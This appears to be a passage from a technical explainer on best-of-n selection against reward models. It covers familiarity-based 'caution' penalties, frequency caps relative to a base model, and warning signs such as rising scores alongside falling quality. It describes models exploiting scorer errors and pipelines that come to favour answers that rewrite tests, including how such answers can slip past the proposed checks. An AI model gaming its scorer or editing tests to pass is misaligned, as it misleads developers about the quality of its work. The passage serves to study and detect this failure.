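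On school mathematics, best-of-n with the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best n and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. In one example, caution moved a long, wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000. The reward model was very misleading on a set of hard, mostly non-mathematical problems, where accuracy at n = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the reward model and familiarity measure combined, and 22.1% with the familiarity measure alone.

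Caution doesn't lower the cap, which is still 512 for best-of-512. The method helps only if harmful answers look unfamiliar to the network. In a stack, whether they do depends on which model's answers the network was trained on. Yu and colleagues used answers from the model they were sampling. If earlier stages have trained that model to rewrite tests, rewritten tests will look familiar and receive little penalty. Training the network on answers from the original base model should work better, though nobody has reported trying it.

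Whether Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative depends on the developer's goal. Penalizing only suspicious answers is clearly better for answering mathematics problems, but by Taylor's converse theorem, protection against harms that nobody can describe requires a limit on every answer.

### Signs that selection has gone too far

If the overall quantile is Q, no group of answers can be more than 1/Q times as common after selection as it was under the base. A developer can test whether a pipeline stays within this cap by counting an easily recognized feature, harmful or not, before and after selection. If 0.02% of base answers edit a test file and 6% of final answers do, the ratio is 300, and the pipeline has exceeded a supposed cap of 100. The test misses changes in features the developer doesn't count. A developer who searches through thousands of features will also find some large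 ratios by chance, so a suspicious result needs checking on new samples.

Low base probabilities among the selected answers are another sign, but only if the developer compares them with the fine-tuned model's probabilities, because every long answer has a tiny probability under any model. If sampling adds no further selection and the average log ratio of fine-tuned to base probability exceeds ln(1/Q), which is 4.6 nats for a cap of 100, some answers must have exceeded the cap. A lower average doesn't show that every answer stayed within it, because this average is a KL divergence and can hide large changes in rare answers. To recognize prompts that are likely to bring out memorized text, He and colleagues look at the largest differences between the two models on individual tokens. But harmful answers that are already fairly common under the base, like the rewritten tests in the coding example,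 don't stand out on either measure.

When a program enforces the cap relative to the original base, its rejection rate is a convenient warning sign. If the rate rises from 5% to 40% after retraining, the new model has moved much further from the base. The overall rate can hide a problem with one kind of request, so the developer should also track the rate for each kind.

Scores that rise while an independent measure of quality falls are the clearest sign that selection is exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that the smallest scorer's ratings kept rising with n after accuracy had begun to fall. Wachi and colleagues, who used another language model to judge quality and safety together, found the same pattern with the reward model that made unsafe answers more common. The judge's errors have to be independent of the scorer's, because two models that both prefer long,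 confident answers will give scores that rise together.

Quality can also fall while a pipeline is within its cap, or keep rising after the pipeline exceeds the cap. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, selection among 8,192 candidates made unsafe answers almost certain, and average quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20, a drop that any test would reveal. Suppose instead that selection raises the harmful rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and that harmful answers have a quality of 0 and ordinary ones 0.8. Average quality then falls by less than 0.001, and a slight improvement in the other answers would hide the drop.
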